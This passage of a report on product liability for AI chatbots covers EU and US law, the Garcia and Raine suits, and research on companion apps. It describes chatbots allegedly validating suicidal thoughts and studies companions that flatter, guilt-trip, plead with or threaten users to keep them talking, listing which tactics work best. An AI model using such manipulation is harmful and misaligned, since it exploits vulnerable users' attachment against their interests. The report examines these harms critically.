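| Injury half as likely | 1 in 20,000 | $2 | $2.00 | $2.20 | No |
| Users value pleading more | 1 in 10,000 | $4 | $4.00 | $4.20 | No |

If the other figures stay the same, the answer changes when the probability of injury falls below about 1 in 18,000. Measuring the risk that precisely would be very hard. A year-long trial with 10,000 users would produce about one injury on average if the true rate were 1 in 10,000, but it could easily produce one injury at half that rate too.

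The value users lose is just as uncertain. People who have grown dependent on a character may be willing to pay the most to keep it as it is, so asking current users could exaggerate the benefit. Users might give a different answer before they subscribe, or after a month away from the app. The calculation leaves out any revenue the maker would lose from shorter conversations, because the test compares a design's risks with its usefulness, not its profitability.

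Averages also don't show who bears the harm. In the starting case, a million people each give up something worth $2 so that 80 people avoid a serious injury. Juries seldom do this arithmetic explicitly, and some would surely think the 80 injuries should count for more than their dollar value.

### Can software have a manufacturing defect?

Every customer who downloads a program normally gets an exact copy, but some copies can still depart from the design. A file may become corrupted on one phone, or a technician may load an outdated model onto a few servers. Users of the affected copies then get something other than what the maker designed, like the buyer of the cracked bottle.

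A rare bad output is much less straightforward. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software around it usually chooses among the likely ones partly at random. Because of this process, called sampling, two people who ask the same question can get different answers. Suppose 100,000 people ask for the safe dose of a medicine, and 99,999 get the right figure while one gets ten times that amount.

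The injured person's lawyer could argue that this answer was a manufacturing defect because it departed from the maker's written rules, which call for accurate answers. The maker might object that the same process produced every answer, but that is also true of a bottler's bottles. A bottler is liable for each bottle that cracks, even if it knew that a small share would, because courts compare the bottle with the intended bottle. The person who got the wrong dose is also no better able than the bottler's customer to find out what went wrong in the process.

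The maker's lawyer could answer that the product is the model and its sampling software, which were identical for everyone. This product could always have given the wrong dose, and the maker chose how much randomness to allow. No design specification lists the right answer to every question. Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Consumer Rights in India*, observe that AI failures often stem from design choices rather than discrete defects. If the claimant treats each answer as a separate unit, they come close to arguing that information itself is the product, which is a difficult claim for reasons unrelated to sampling.

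If the wrong dose is a manufacturing defect, the injured person doesn't need to propose a safer design, but if it is a design defect, they may have to show that a dose filter, different training or less random sampling would have prevented the error at a reasonable cost.

The maker has the better argument for errors that recur at a steady rate, since its engineers can measure the rate and reduce it by changing the design. Also, if courts treated OpenAI's Model Spec as a blueprint and every response that broke it as a manufacturing defect, the company could reduce its liability by publishing vaguer rules. But the bottle analogy is a serious one, and a court might well accept it if the court mainly wanted to spare injured people from having to prove how a neural network went wrong.

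### Where the legal and engineering lines part

Suppose developers build a filter to recognise users in crisis but set its threshold wrongly, so it misses most of them. An engineer would call this a malfunction, because the filter doesn't do what its specification requires. A lawyer would probably treat it as a design defect, because every copy of the app has the same faulty filter.

A design can also be defective even when it works, and showing that the product did what the maker wanted is no defence in law. The pleading character may follow its system prompt, meet the release metric and pass every test the company runs, yet fail the risk-utility test.

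Some malfunctions, however, fall outside product liability, which typically covers injury and property damage. The false login policy from Cursor's support bot annoyed customers but caused neither, and Jake Moffatt lost only money.

### The European Union's new directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) defines software as a product, which was unclear under the 1985 product liability rules it replaces. The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), the adopted text with its explanatory recitals, extends this to programs that run in the cloud and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. The rules also cover chatbots that companies offer for free in the course of business, but not free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside any commercial activity.

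The directive has a single standard of defectiveness instead of three categories. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person has a right to expect, or that the law requires. Courts judge this by what the public at large is entitled to expect, regardless of what the injured person believed. The standard resembles the consumer expectations test, but a court can decide that people have a right to more safety than they have learned to expect from companion apps.

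Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and the product's ability to keep learning. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as predictable misuse by children. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a notice that characters are fictional would not be enough by itself. A claimant doesn't have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. The release of a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

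Under these rules, courts largely do not have to decide whether a rare bad output is a manufacturing or a design defect. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm the behaviour causes. A court can therefore ask whether the public may expect a chatbot not to recommend a tenfold dose.

The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Personal injury includes medically recognised harm to psychological health, which the recitals describe as certified harm that affects a person's general state of health and could require therapy or medical treatment. A depressive illness could qualify, but a few nights of poor sleep or a feeling of loneliness probably would not. Purely financial loss is not covered, so a customer in Moffatt's position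 would still have to rely on other law.

The rules on evidence may matter most for harm by design, because the company usually holds the proof of what it selected for. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the company to compile new documents from its records. Someone injured by a chatbot character that pleads with users could ask for the A/B test results that led the company to release it.

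The claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But courts must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. The third ground, which the recitals illustrate with an exploding glass bottle, will seldom help a person harmed by design, because a chatbot character that pleads fluently and in keeping with its role is not obviously malfunctioning.

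Such a claimant could rely on another presumption. If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect is likely, or that it is a likely cause of the injury. The recitals mention machine learning as one source of complexity, and to use the presumption, claimants do not have to explain how an AI system works. The easier standard for causation could matter in psychological cases, since a depressive illness may have several causes. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

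It also has defences, such as proof that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may remove that defence in some circumstances. A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect comes from software under its control, including updates or the lack of updates needed for safety. A company that changes its chatbot every few months therefore cannot avoid liability by showing that one of its own updates introduced the defect after the sale.

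### When the new rules apply

Member states must have national laws in force by 9 December 2026. As first published, the directive applied to products placed on the market "after 9 December", while the 1985 rules continued for products from before that date, so neither covered products launched on 9 December itself. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the wording to "after 8 December 2026". The EU published the correction in May 2026.

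Products already on the market stay under the old rules, but a substantially modified product counts as a new release, even if the modification is a software update. It is unclear how many chatbot updates would qualify. Where product safety rules set no threshold, an update is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard. A new model that made a companion chatbot far more persuasive might qualify, while a minor change of tone probably would not.

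National laws were still incomplete days before the deadline. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, a law firm's survey from September 2026, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and that twelve other states had drafts. Baird (2026) listed seven states without a published draft at that point, including France, Ireland and Austria. Germany has since passed its law, which takes effect on 9 December. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) describes it as the first comprehensive revision of German product liability since 1989. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported that Austria published a draft in October but had not put a government bill before parliament by 4 December. A directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so people in states that miss the deadline may have to rely on older rules for a time.

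The European Commission had also proposed a separate directive on AI liability, but it formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025, according to Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues (2026) in *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that, a year later, members of the European Parliament were divided over whether to bring such rules back.

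### Services, speech and juries

In the United States, a chatbot company can argue that it provides a service, to which strict product liability does not apply. Sharkey replies that courts created this exception largely to protect professionals, such as doctors and accountants, who exercise judgement for a client. One California court described a service as direct human action or performance, and no human acts when a chatbot answers a user. Sharkey wants courts to consider instead whether a technology exposes society to grave and widespread harm.

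Her reply is convincing about the purpose of the exception but less so about the proposed replacement. The scale of a danger is a reason to want liability, but it doesn't show that something is a product, since a large accounting firm's services can also do widespread harm. Legislatures can settle the matter more cleanly, as the EU has done for software, though the directive doesn't cover services as such. India's Consumer Protection Act covers defective services as well as products, but Kumar and colleagues point out that it excludes free services, which may leave users of free chatbots without a claim.

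Another objection is that a chatbot produces speech. Even the EU's broad definition of a product excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book. If a guidebook wrongly calls a mushroom edible, the reader cannot sue the publisher under the directive, and a chatbot company could argue that the same sentence should be treated no differently when its model writes it. In the United States, the company could also argue that the First Amendment protects speech.

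Claimants can answer that they are challenging the design of the software, not any opinion it expressed. This argument works well for features such as unlimited sessions or a missing age check, which a court can assess without reading the conversation. It works less well for a wrong dose, where the content of the answer caused the harm. The pleading character is somewhere between the two. It affects users through words, but the complaint is that the company chose a version that pleads with everyone who tries to leave, whatever words it uses. European courts have yet to decide how far the directive's exclusion of information covers a chatbot's answers.

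Critics of design liability also object that it lets juries redesign complex products. Jurors hear from one injured person but not from the many users who liked the disputed feature, and they judge the design already knowing that someone was hurt. A change that would have helped this claimant may hurt other people, and juries in different states could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

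The requirement of a reasonable alternative design partly answers this objection, because the jury compares the product with a specific alternative and doesn't have to invent one. Jurors have long made such comparisons for cars and machine tools with the help of expert witnesses. Sharkey adds that lawsuits reveal information that regulators lack about risks. She favours combining lawsuits with safety review before release, as the United States does for medicines.

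Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, is sceptical of new regulation and defends the general rules that courts already apply case by case. In his view, legislators who write rules for a new technology have to guess how it will develop, and large companies tend to shape the rules in their own favour. Courts can at least wait for an actual injury and evidence about it. But this advantage over legislatures doesn't make jurors any better at telling a risk of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 20,000. They would need data from the company, and a disclosure order could not produce that data if nobody there had measured the harm.

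## How courts have treated harm from chatbot design

No court has yet held a chatbot maker liable for a death or an injury. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, surveyed court dockets and attorneys general's websites on behalf of an app maker and found no such judgment up to 25 October 2026, and none appears to have followed since. The Air Canada decision concerned an airline and only a financial loss. Most of the public record on dangerous chatbot design therefore consists of allegations, along with one detailed preliminary ruling.

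### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. He talked mainly to chatbots based on *Game of Thrones* characters, and also to one that claimed to be a licensed therapist. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he became addicted within a couple of months, spent more time alone and quit his school basketball team. A human therapist who didn't know about the app attributed his problems to social media. Setzer died by suicide in February 2024. That October, Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google.

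In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed one claim and let the others proceed. Her order of 20 May 2025 did not determine why Setzer died, because a judge deciding whether a case can go forward assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether they would amount to a valid claim.

| Claim | Result | Conway's reason |
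|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | Survived | The app is a product as far as the alleged defects lie in the app itself |
| Negligence | Survived | Releasing the app allegedly created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control |
| Failure to warn | Survived | Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers |
| Deceptive trade practices | Survived | Characters allegedly insisted that they were real people |
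| Breach of a Florida law on sexual conduct towards children online | Survived | Neither side had argued the point in enough detail |
| Unjust enrichment | Survived | The company received fees and personal data, perhaps without giving enough in return |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed | Garcia alleged no offensive physical contact, and the conduct was not directed at her |

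Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Garcia alleged that engineers had first built the underlying model at Google, which declined to release an earlier chatbot model in 2021 on safety and fairness grounds, and that Google later supplied the computing power the app needed. Conway held that these allegations could make Google liable as the maker of a component and for aiding and abetting. She reasoned in part that Google's own employees had researched the dangers, so the company may have known about them. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the court could not yet consider evidence of what Google did to correct the problems after 2021. The reasoning also gives companies a reason not to study the danger, since a company that never had would be harder to accuse of knowing about it.

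The defendants also argued that Character.AI was a service, so strict liability did not apply. The Restatement that Florida's courts follow doesn't define a product and gives only tangible examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products, and earlier plaintiffs had lost when they blamed the contents of a video game or of *Dungeons & Dragons* books. But a Florida trial court had found Lyft's app to be a product after a Lyft driver hit someone. The injured person blamed the app for distracting the driver, not for any idea it expressed.

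Conway drew the same distinction. Garcia's complaints about sexual conversations and remarks about suicide concerned content. She also complained about the app's design, alleging that it did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. Conway held that the app was a product for claims that arose from defects like these rather than from ideas or expressions within the app. Although the conversations may have harmed Setzer, Conway reasoned that they were possible only because of the alleged defects.

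This distinction does not match the one between malfunction and harm by design. All the design complaints were about things the company had chosen to include or leave out. Conway's approach may therefore suit claims of harm by design better than claims about errors in an answer, such as the wrong medical advice alleged in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

The distinction between design and expression is also hard to apply to a product whose output is text. Garcia objected to the dots that appeared on screen as if a person were typing, which are part of the interface, and to characters that wrote "Uhm", which is text from the model. Conway counted human mannerisms as design without explaining why they were not also expression.

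### The open question about speech

The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment barred every claim, because the characters' output was speech that users had a right to receive. Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of young male customers. But the company first had to show that the output was speech.

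Character.AI compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects. Judge Conway replied that the company had to explain how the two were alike, since the Supreme Court protected games because they communicate ideas through devices such as plot and dialogue. She also cited a 2024 opinion about social media by Justice Amy Coney Barrett. Barrett wrote that an algorithm carries out people's choices if they write it to remove posts that support a particular view, but she questioned whether any person makes an expressive choice when an AI model is left to decide which posts are hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second case. She was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at that stage, but she did not hold that it wasn't.

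*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the free-speech group FIRE, calls this analysis cursory and argues that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. The criticism has some merit, because Conway accepted that the right at stake belonged to users but assessed the output by asking whether a person had chosen to express it.

Companies may find the speech defence risky, however. To show that a chatbot's words express human choices, a company would probably point to its written rules, training data and reward signals. A plaintiff would want the same evidence to show that the company had designed the behaviour.

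### Settlement and bankruptcy

The parties settled before any higher court ruled on these questions. A defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. On 7 January 2026 the parties told Conway that they had agreed in principle to settle. She closed the case, and they had 90 days to complete the deal or reopen it for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

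Moen reports that in July a California probate court approved a global settlement with numerous claimants. Garcia's side dismissed the case with prejudice on 15 October, which means they cannot bring the same claims again. Three other suits by families against the company also ended in settlements that month. The terms of Garcia's settlement are not on the docket.

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or finds a buyer, and Character Technologies is seeking a sale under court supervision. Its announcement referred to "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", as quoted in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026). Investors had valued the company at more than $1 billion in March 2023, when it had no revenue. Lawsuits were evidently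 one of several burdens, so the bankruptcy is weak evidence of whether Garcia would have won.

### Both kinds of harm in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and later confided in it about his anxiety. He died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* for the family alleges both malfunction and harm by design.

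The allegations of malfunction concern safeguards. The Raines say that OpenAI's systems could detect a user in crisis and end a conversation, and routinely refused requests for copyrighted text, but never stopped a conversation with their son. They also infer from results published with GPT-5 that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o, the model he used, almost entirely on single questions. GPT-4o scored 100% for handling requests for self-harm instructions on such tests, but 73.5% on tests with several exchanges. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

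Allegations of harm by design concern features that worked as intended. The Raines say ChatGPT "was functioning exactly as designed" when it validated their son's darkest thoughts. They object to its memory, which OpenAI turned on by default, and to its human-like empathy, flattery and invitations to keep talking. They allege that OpenAI intended these features to foster psychological dependence.

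They also blame changes to OpenAI's written rules for ChatGPT. In its 2022 guidelines, OpenAI told ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that promoted, encouraged or depicted self-harm. In the Model Spec of May 2024, it told the model to give people a space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources where applicable, and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on risky situations, but still forbade the model to encourage or enable it.

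The alleged conversations contain both kinds of harm under those rules. Any reply that encouraged Adam Raine to die, or helped him plan it, was a malfunction because it broke the ban on enabling self-harm. The chatbot was working as designed when it stayed in the conversation, because the rules required it to. The two problems could also make each other worse, since a rule against leaving the conversation keeps a distressed user talking while the safeguards weaken.

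The Raines call the weakening of safeguards a "distraction" from the rule changes. A jury would presumably judge a deliberate decision to drop a rule more harshly than a safeguard that gradually stopped working. The Raines' product claims use the same legal categories for both, alleging defective design and missing warnings but no manufacturing defect.

The Raines read the 2022 guidelines as forbidding any discussion of suicide, which is questionable because the text they quote deals with requests for harmful content. A teenager who says he feels hopeless isn't requesting such content, and a flat refusal could leave him without help. The Raines also cite clinicians who recommended that ChatGPT immediately say it is not human and refer the user to people who can help, rather than just refuse.

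The timing of the rule changes is weak evidence that they increased Adam Raine's use. His use rose from under an hour a day in December 2024 to nearly four hours in March 2025. The February change fell within this period, but his parents say his distress was also growing, which could explain the rise.

OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam Raine's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also said he had told ChatGPT that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), OpenAI added that he had described repeatedly reaching out to people in his life.

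The 100 referrals are evidence that one safeguard often worked, but they don't refute the complaint about design, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line and invite the user to keep talking in the same reply. His earlier suicidal thoughts may weaken the claim that ChatGPT caused his death, but a court could also find that users with such a history most need a safer design.

### The coordinated California cases

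The Raines' suit is now part of a larger proceeding, JCCP 5431, which lets one judge in San Francisco manage cases that raise similar questions. Judge Stephen Murphy joined twelve suits from four counties in an order of 3 February, the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Some of the suits concern deaths, and others were brought by people who say ChatGPT harmed them psychologically.

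OpenAI supported coordination, but the Raines and First County Bank opposed it. The bank is the executor for Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself. It alleges that ChatGPT convinced him he was a warrior with a divine purpose. A federal judge has let a separate suit over the same deaths continue, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

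Murphy put all twelve cases on hold until a trial judge took over the joint proceeding. In the meantime, the parties could not file motions over the disclosure of evidence or continue to dispute whether the claims were legally valid. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more suits against OpenAI on 14 October, and the organisation expects them to join the proceeding. The proceeding has not yet led to a finding that ChatGPT is defective.

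Coordinating the cases before one judge works well for claims of harm by design, because the judge can examine what OpenAI knew about a feature and why the company chose it. But each plaintiff will still have to show that the feature injured a particular person.

### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

The most similar case to have reached a verdict concerns social media. In March 2026, in *K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube*, a Los Angeles jury found that both companies had been negligent and had failed to warn of their products' dangers. The plaintiff, a young woman known by her initials, alleged that features such as endless scrolling and autoplay had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. The jury awarded her $6 million in damages, and both companies said they would appeal.

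The verdict matters for chatbots because the jury heard evidence about features that worked as the companies intended, such as endless scrolling and automatic play, and still held the companies responsible for the harm.

The Los Angeles jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube does not settle whether software like theirs is a product, because a negligence claim doesn't require one. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida noted in Garcia's case that courts disagreed about whether social media platforms are products. One California judge had found Facebook more like a service, while another treated alleged defects in the functions of social media platforms like defects in physical goods.

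Chatbots also differ from social media in ways that help each side. A plaintiff can separate an endless feed from speech more easily than a chatbot's flattery, because the feed works the same way whatever the posts contain. But other people write most social media posts, whereas a chatbot company trained the model that writes the replies, so the company can less easily blame someone else for the content. In any case, one jury's verdict doesn't bind other courts, and an appeal could overturn it.

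In August 2026, Meta settled a separate dispute with state attorneys general over teenagers' use of social media. The settlement set no legal precedent, but Bernard and Hendrix suggest that it may have made the states more eager to sue technology companies.

### Why nine states sued over claims of safety

The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed coordinated suits against OpenAI in their own courts. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states' main charge is that the company made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. The states cite examples such as the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+ and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. They also make claims about children's data and treat the chatbot's flattery and imitation of human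 emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to build dependence.

The states rely mainly on consumer protection law, which lets them avoid several of the hardest questions in a product liability case. A family may have to show that a safer design was feasible and that the existing one caused a particular injury. A state can instead compare what OpenAI told the public with how ChatGPT behaved, and generally doesn't need to prove that ChatGPT is a product or that the company's claims caused anyone's death. The free-speech defence is also weaker, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising and the company made these statements itself.

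The difference between malfunction and harm by design matters less here too. If OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT was suitable for a 13-year-old when it wasn't, the claim was misleading whether the danger came from a broken filter or from a feature that worked as designed.

Private plaintiffs gain less from consumer protection law. Under the Florida statute that Garcia used, she had to allege actual damages and show that the deception had affected her son. Conway noted that Garcia never specifically alleged that her son believed the therapist characters were licensed. The claim survived because he allegedly believed the characters were real.

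The states' approach may not make chatbots safer, because a company can respond by making more modest claims without changing the product. The states must still prove that ChatGPT was dangerous enough to make the claims misleading. None of the suits had led to a ruling by 25 October, according to Moen.

### User conduct and causation

Makers also argue that they are not responsible for what users decide to do. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI told a federal court that it could not have known the gunman's plans and denied any duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. The company has also raised a free speech defence. A widow who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack disputes that defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In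 Shooting Suit*.

Conway considered a similar argument about responsibility in Garcia's case. Under Florida law, a defendant normally has no duty to prevent another person's suicide unless it has taken custody of that person, as a hospital might. Garcia argued that the company's control over its app was enough, but Conway noted that Garcia had cited no authority for this. Conway instead allowed the negligence claim to proceed because the defendants had allegedly released something that created a foreseeable risk to others. If other courts follow this reasoning, a user's own decision will not automatically protect the maker, though a jury could still find that the decision was the real cause.

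A judge can also act to protect a plaintiff before deciding who is liable. In April 2026, a woman told a San Francisco court that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before she sued. The judge kept the account blocked and ordered the company to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

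Causation may be the hardest thing to prove at trial. In lawsuits over toxic substances, some American courts have asked whether exposure at least doubled the risk of an illness. If the risk more than doubled, the exposure probably caused any given case of the illness.

Suppose three in 100,000 users of a flattering chatbot suffer a serious injury, compared with one in 100,000 users of a plainer version. Flattery would account for two of every three injuries among the flattering chatbot's users, and a jury could conclude that it probably caused a particular user's injury. If the plainer version's rate were two in 100,000, flattery would account for only one injury in three. The design would still be dangerous, but a plaintiff would need more evidence about their own case.

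Chat logs can provide some of that evidence because they record what the chatbot told a particular person and how that person responded. But they cannot show what the person would have done with a safer chatbot. Garcia did not have to prove this to get past the motion to dismiss, and the case settled before a jury could consider it.

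## Companion chatbots and the techniques that keep users talking

Researchers can learn how people would have behaved with a different chatbot, at least on average, by giving some people a clingy one and others a plainer one. Several teams have run such experiments, both with companion chatbots and with general assistants that behave like them.

### How aiming for longer chats can produce dependence

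Suppose the maker of a companion app runs an A/B test on two versions of a character and keeps the one people talk to longer. Staff don't need to know why it won. It may have ended each reply with a question. In the next round the winner may be slightly warmer, and in the one after that it may sound sad when people leave. After 20 rounds the character is very hard to stop talking to, even though no version had a fault and nobody at the company proposed making users dependent.

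A maker that aims for a high return rate will end up with a slightly different character than one that aims for long sessions. A character built for long sessions will tend to put off the end of a conversation, while one built for return visits will tend to give people a reason to come back, such as memory or an unfinished story. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports examples of both, from interviews with 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Most of them also shared parts of their chats. One man told his companion that he felt a bit down, talked about it and felt better. The companion then asked him to describe the better feeling and offered to sweet-talk him for a while. When another man was leaving for school, his companion said it wanted to hear that night how his day had gone.

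*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) uses attachment theory to explain the appeal of such characters. The theory holds that people under stress seek out someone they see as reliable and protective. A companion chatbot is available at any hour, validates what the user feels and doesn't seem to judge. Human friends do some of this, but they aren't always available, and they disagree and have problems of their own. In one survey the paper cites, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked their chatbot below all their human relationships.

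Users may also feel that they have to look after the companion. People usually want to comfort someone who seems distressed, so if a character says it will be lonely, leaving feels like abandoning it. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees said that her companion kept asking whether she really loved him or only used him to meet some need, and kept doubting her when she swore that she loved him. De Freitas argues that this makes leaving harder, because the user not only loses a source of comfort but also deserts someone who appears to need help. The theory has some supporting evidence, and De Freitas lists predictions that researchers could still test, such as that pleas should work better on more attached users.

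In users' accounts, a chatbot's memory strengthens both effects. One woman in the interviews took it as a sign that her companion cared about her when he remembered small details from days earlier.

Human relationships often end without anyone deciding to end them, because people move away or change jobs. A companion chatbot stays available for as long as its maker runs it. Knox and colleagues call this the absence of natural endpoints and cite Replika users who felt guilt and shame about deleting or neglecting a companion. They cite the Tamagotchi, a pocket-sized digital pet from the 1990s, as a gentler precedent. Some well-tended Tamagotchis grew up, found a partner and left, so the child's responsibility for them ended happily. According to *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), no major platform has deliberately designed an ending for companion relationships. A company that judges its product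 by how often users return has little reason to build one.

Some of what the interviewees described looks more like malfunction. One companion threatened suicide when a user wanted to break up with him. Another user's companion kept turning conversations towards sex after she told him she disliked it. The interviews cannot establish the cause of either behaviour. The companion who threatened suicide was created by another user and based on a book character with a mental illness, so the threat may have come from that description. Chen and Hiniker also recruited partly by contacting people who had posted publicly about their relationships, so their sample of 16 cannot be used to estimate how common such experiences are.

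### Replies to a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues studied one technique in detail, the reply a companion gives when a user says goodbye. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, and found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three datasets. In long conversations, the share could exceed half. A manipulative reply to a farewell will therefore reach the most engaged users most often.

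The researchers then sent 200 farewells to each of six companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with a character before sending a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. They judged 59% of replies manipulative on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai, 13.5% on Chai and none on Flourish, the wellness app included as a contrast. The published figure of 37%, which De Freitas and colleagues describe as over one-third in an April 2026 summary, is the average for the five apps other than Flourish. The share across all 1,200 farewells is 31%.

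They found six tactics and tested five of them in experiments with more than 3,300 American adults. The table combines the results. Some replies in the audit used more than one tactic, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Reply to a goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average messages sent after the goodbye | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
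| Implies that leaving hurts the companion | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Presses the user to answer a question | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Describes holding the user back | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Neutral goodbye, for comparison | – | 0.23 | 46 |

In an experiment, 1,161 people each chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, said goodbye and received a randomly assigned reply. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. The most effective reply was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." The researchers based their claim that manipulative replies increased engagement up to 14-fold on this comparison. In absolute terms, people sent about three more messages and stayed for 98 seconds instead of 16.

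Participants also rated how they felt when they read the reply. Curiosity explained why people stayed after a reply that hinted at one more thing. For all five tactics, anger explained some of the extra messages but not the extra time, probably because people wrote back briefly to protest. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the increase. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that three-quarters of the users said again that they were leaving. Many did so politely, and some offered to come back later.

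The 14-fold figure probably overstates the power of manipulation. The neutral reply closed the conversation by wishing the user a calm and peaceful day, whereas the promise of one more thing left it unfinished. An innocent question, such as whether to save the chat, might also have drawn several replies, but the experiment did not include one. Participants also said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so staying did not keep them from sleep or work.

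In a further experiment, 1,160 people talked to the companion for five or 15 minutes before saying goodbye. The hint worked equally well after both, so it doesn't seem to depend on an established relationship. In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from a fictional app and said how they would react. Pleading and physical restraint made them much more likely to say they would quit, but the hint did not. Tracking cancellations might therefore alert a company to characters that were too needy, but it would not alert the company to the hint, which keeps people talking longest.

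None of this shows whether the makers intended the behaviour. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether it came from optimisation, developers' prompts or side effects of training, and whether the designers knew how common it was. On Character.ai, PolyBuzz and Talkie, they tested popular characters, and on Character.ai users write the characters. The rates of manipulative replies also don't closely match how the apps make money. Of the five apps that gave such replies, the three that carried advertising had the two highest rates and the lowest.

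Flourish's clean result shows that a companion app can avoid manipulating users who try to leave. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of humanlike chatbots, goes further and treats the result as an indication that such manipulation is a design choice. But Flourish differs from the other apps in purpose, audience and legal form, and one app cannot show which difference mattered or whether anyone at the other five companies chose to make their chatbots plead with users to stay.

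### Dependence and loneliness in longer trials

An extra minute of conversation does little harm, but dependence would do more, and researchers have to follow people for weeks to measure it.

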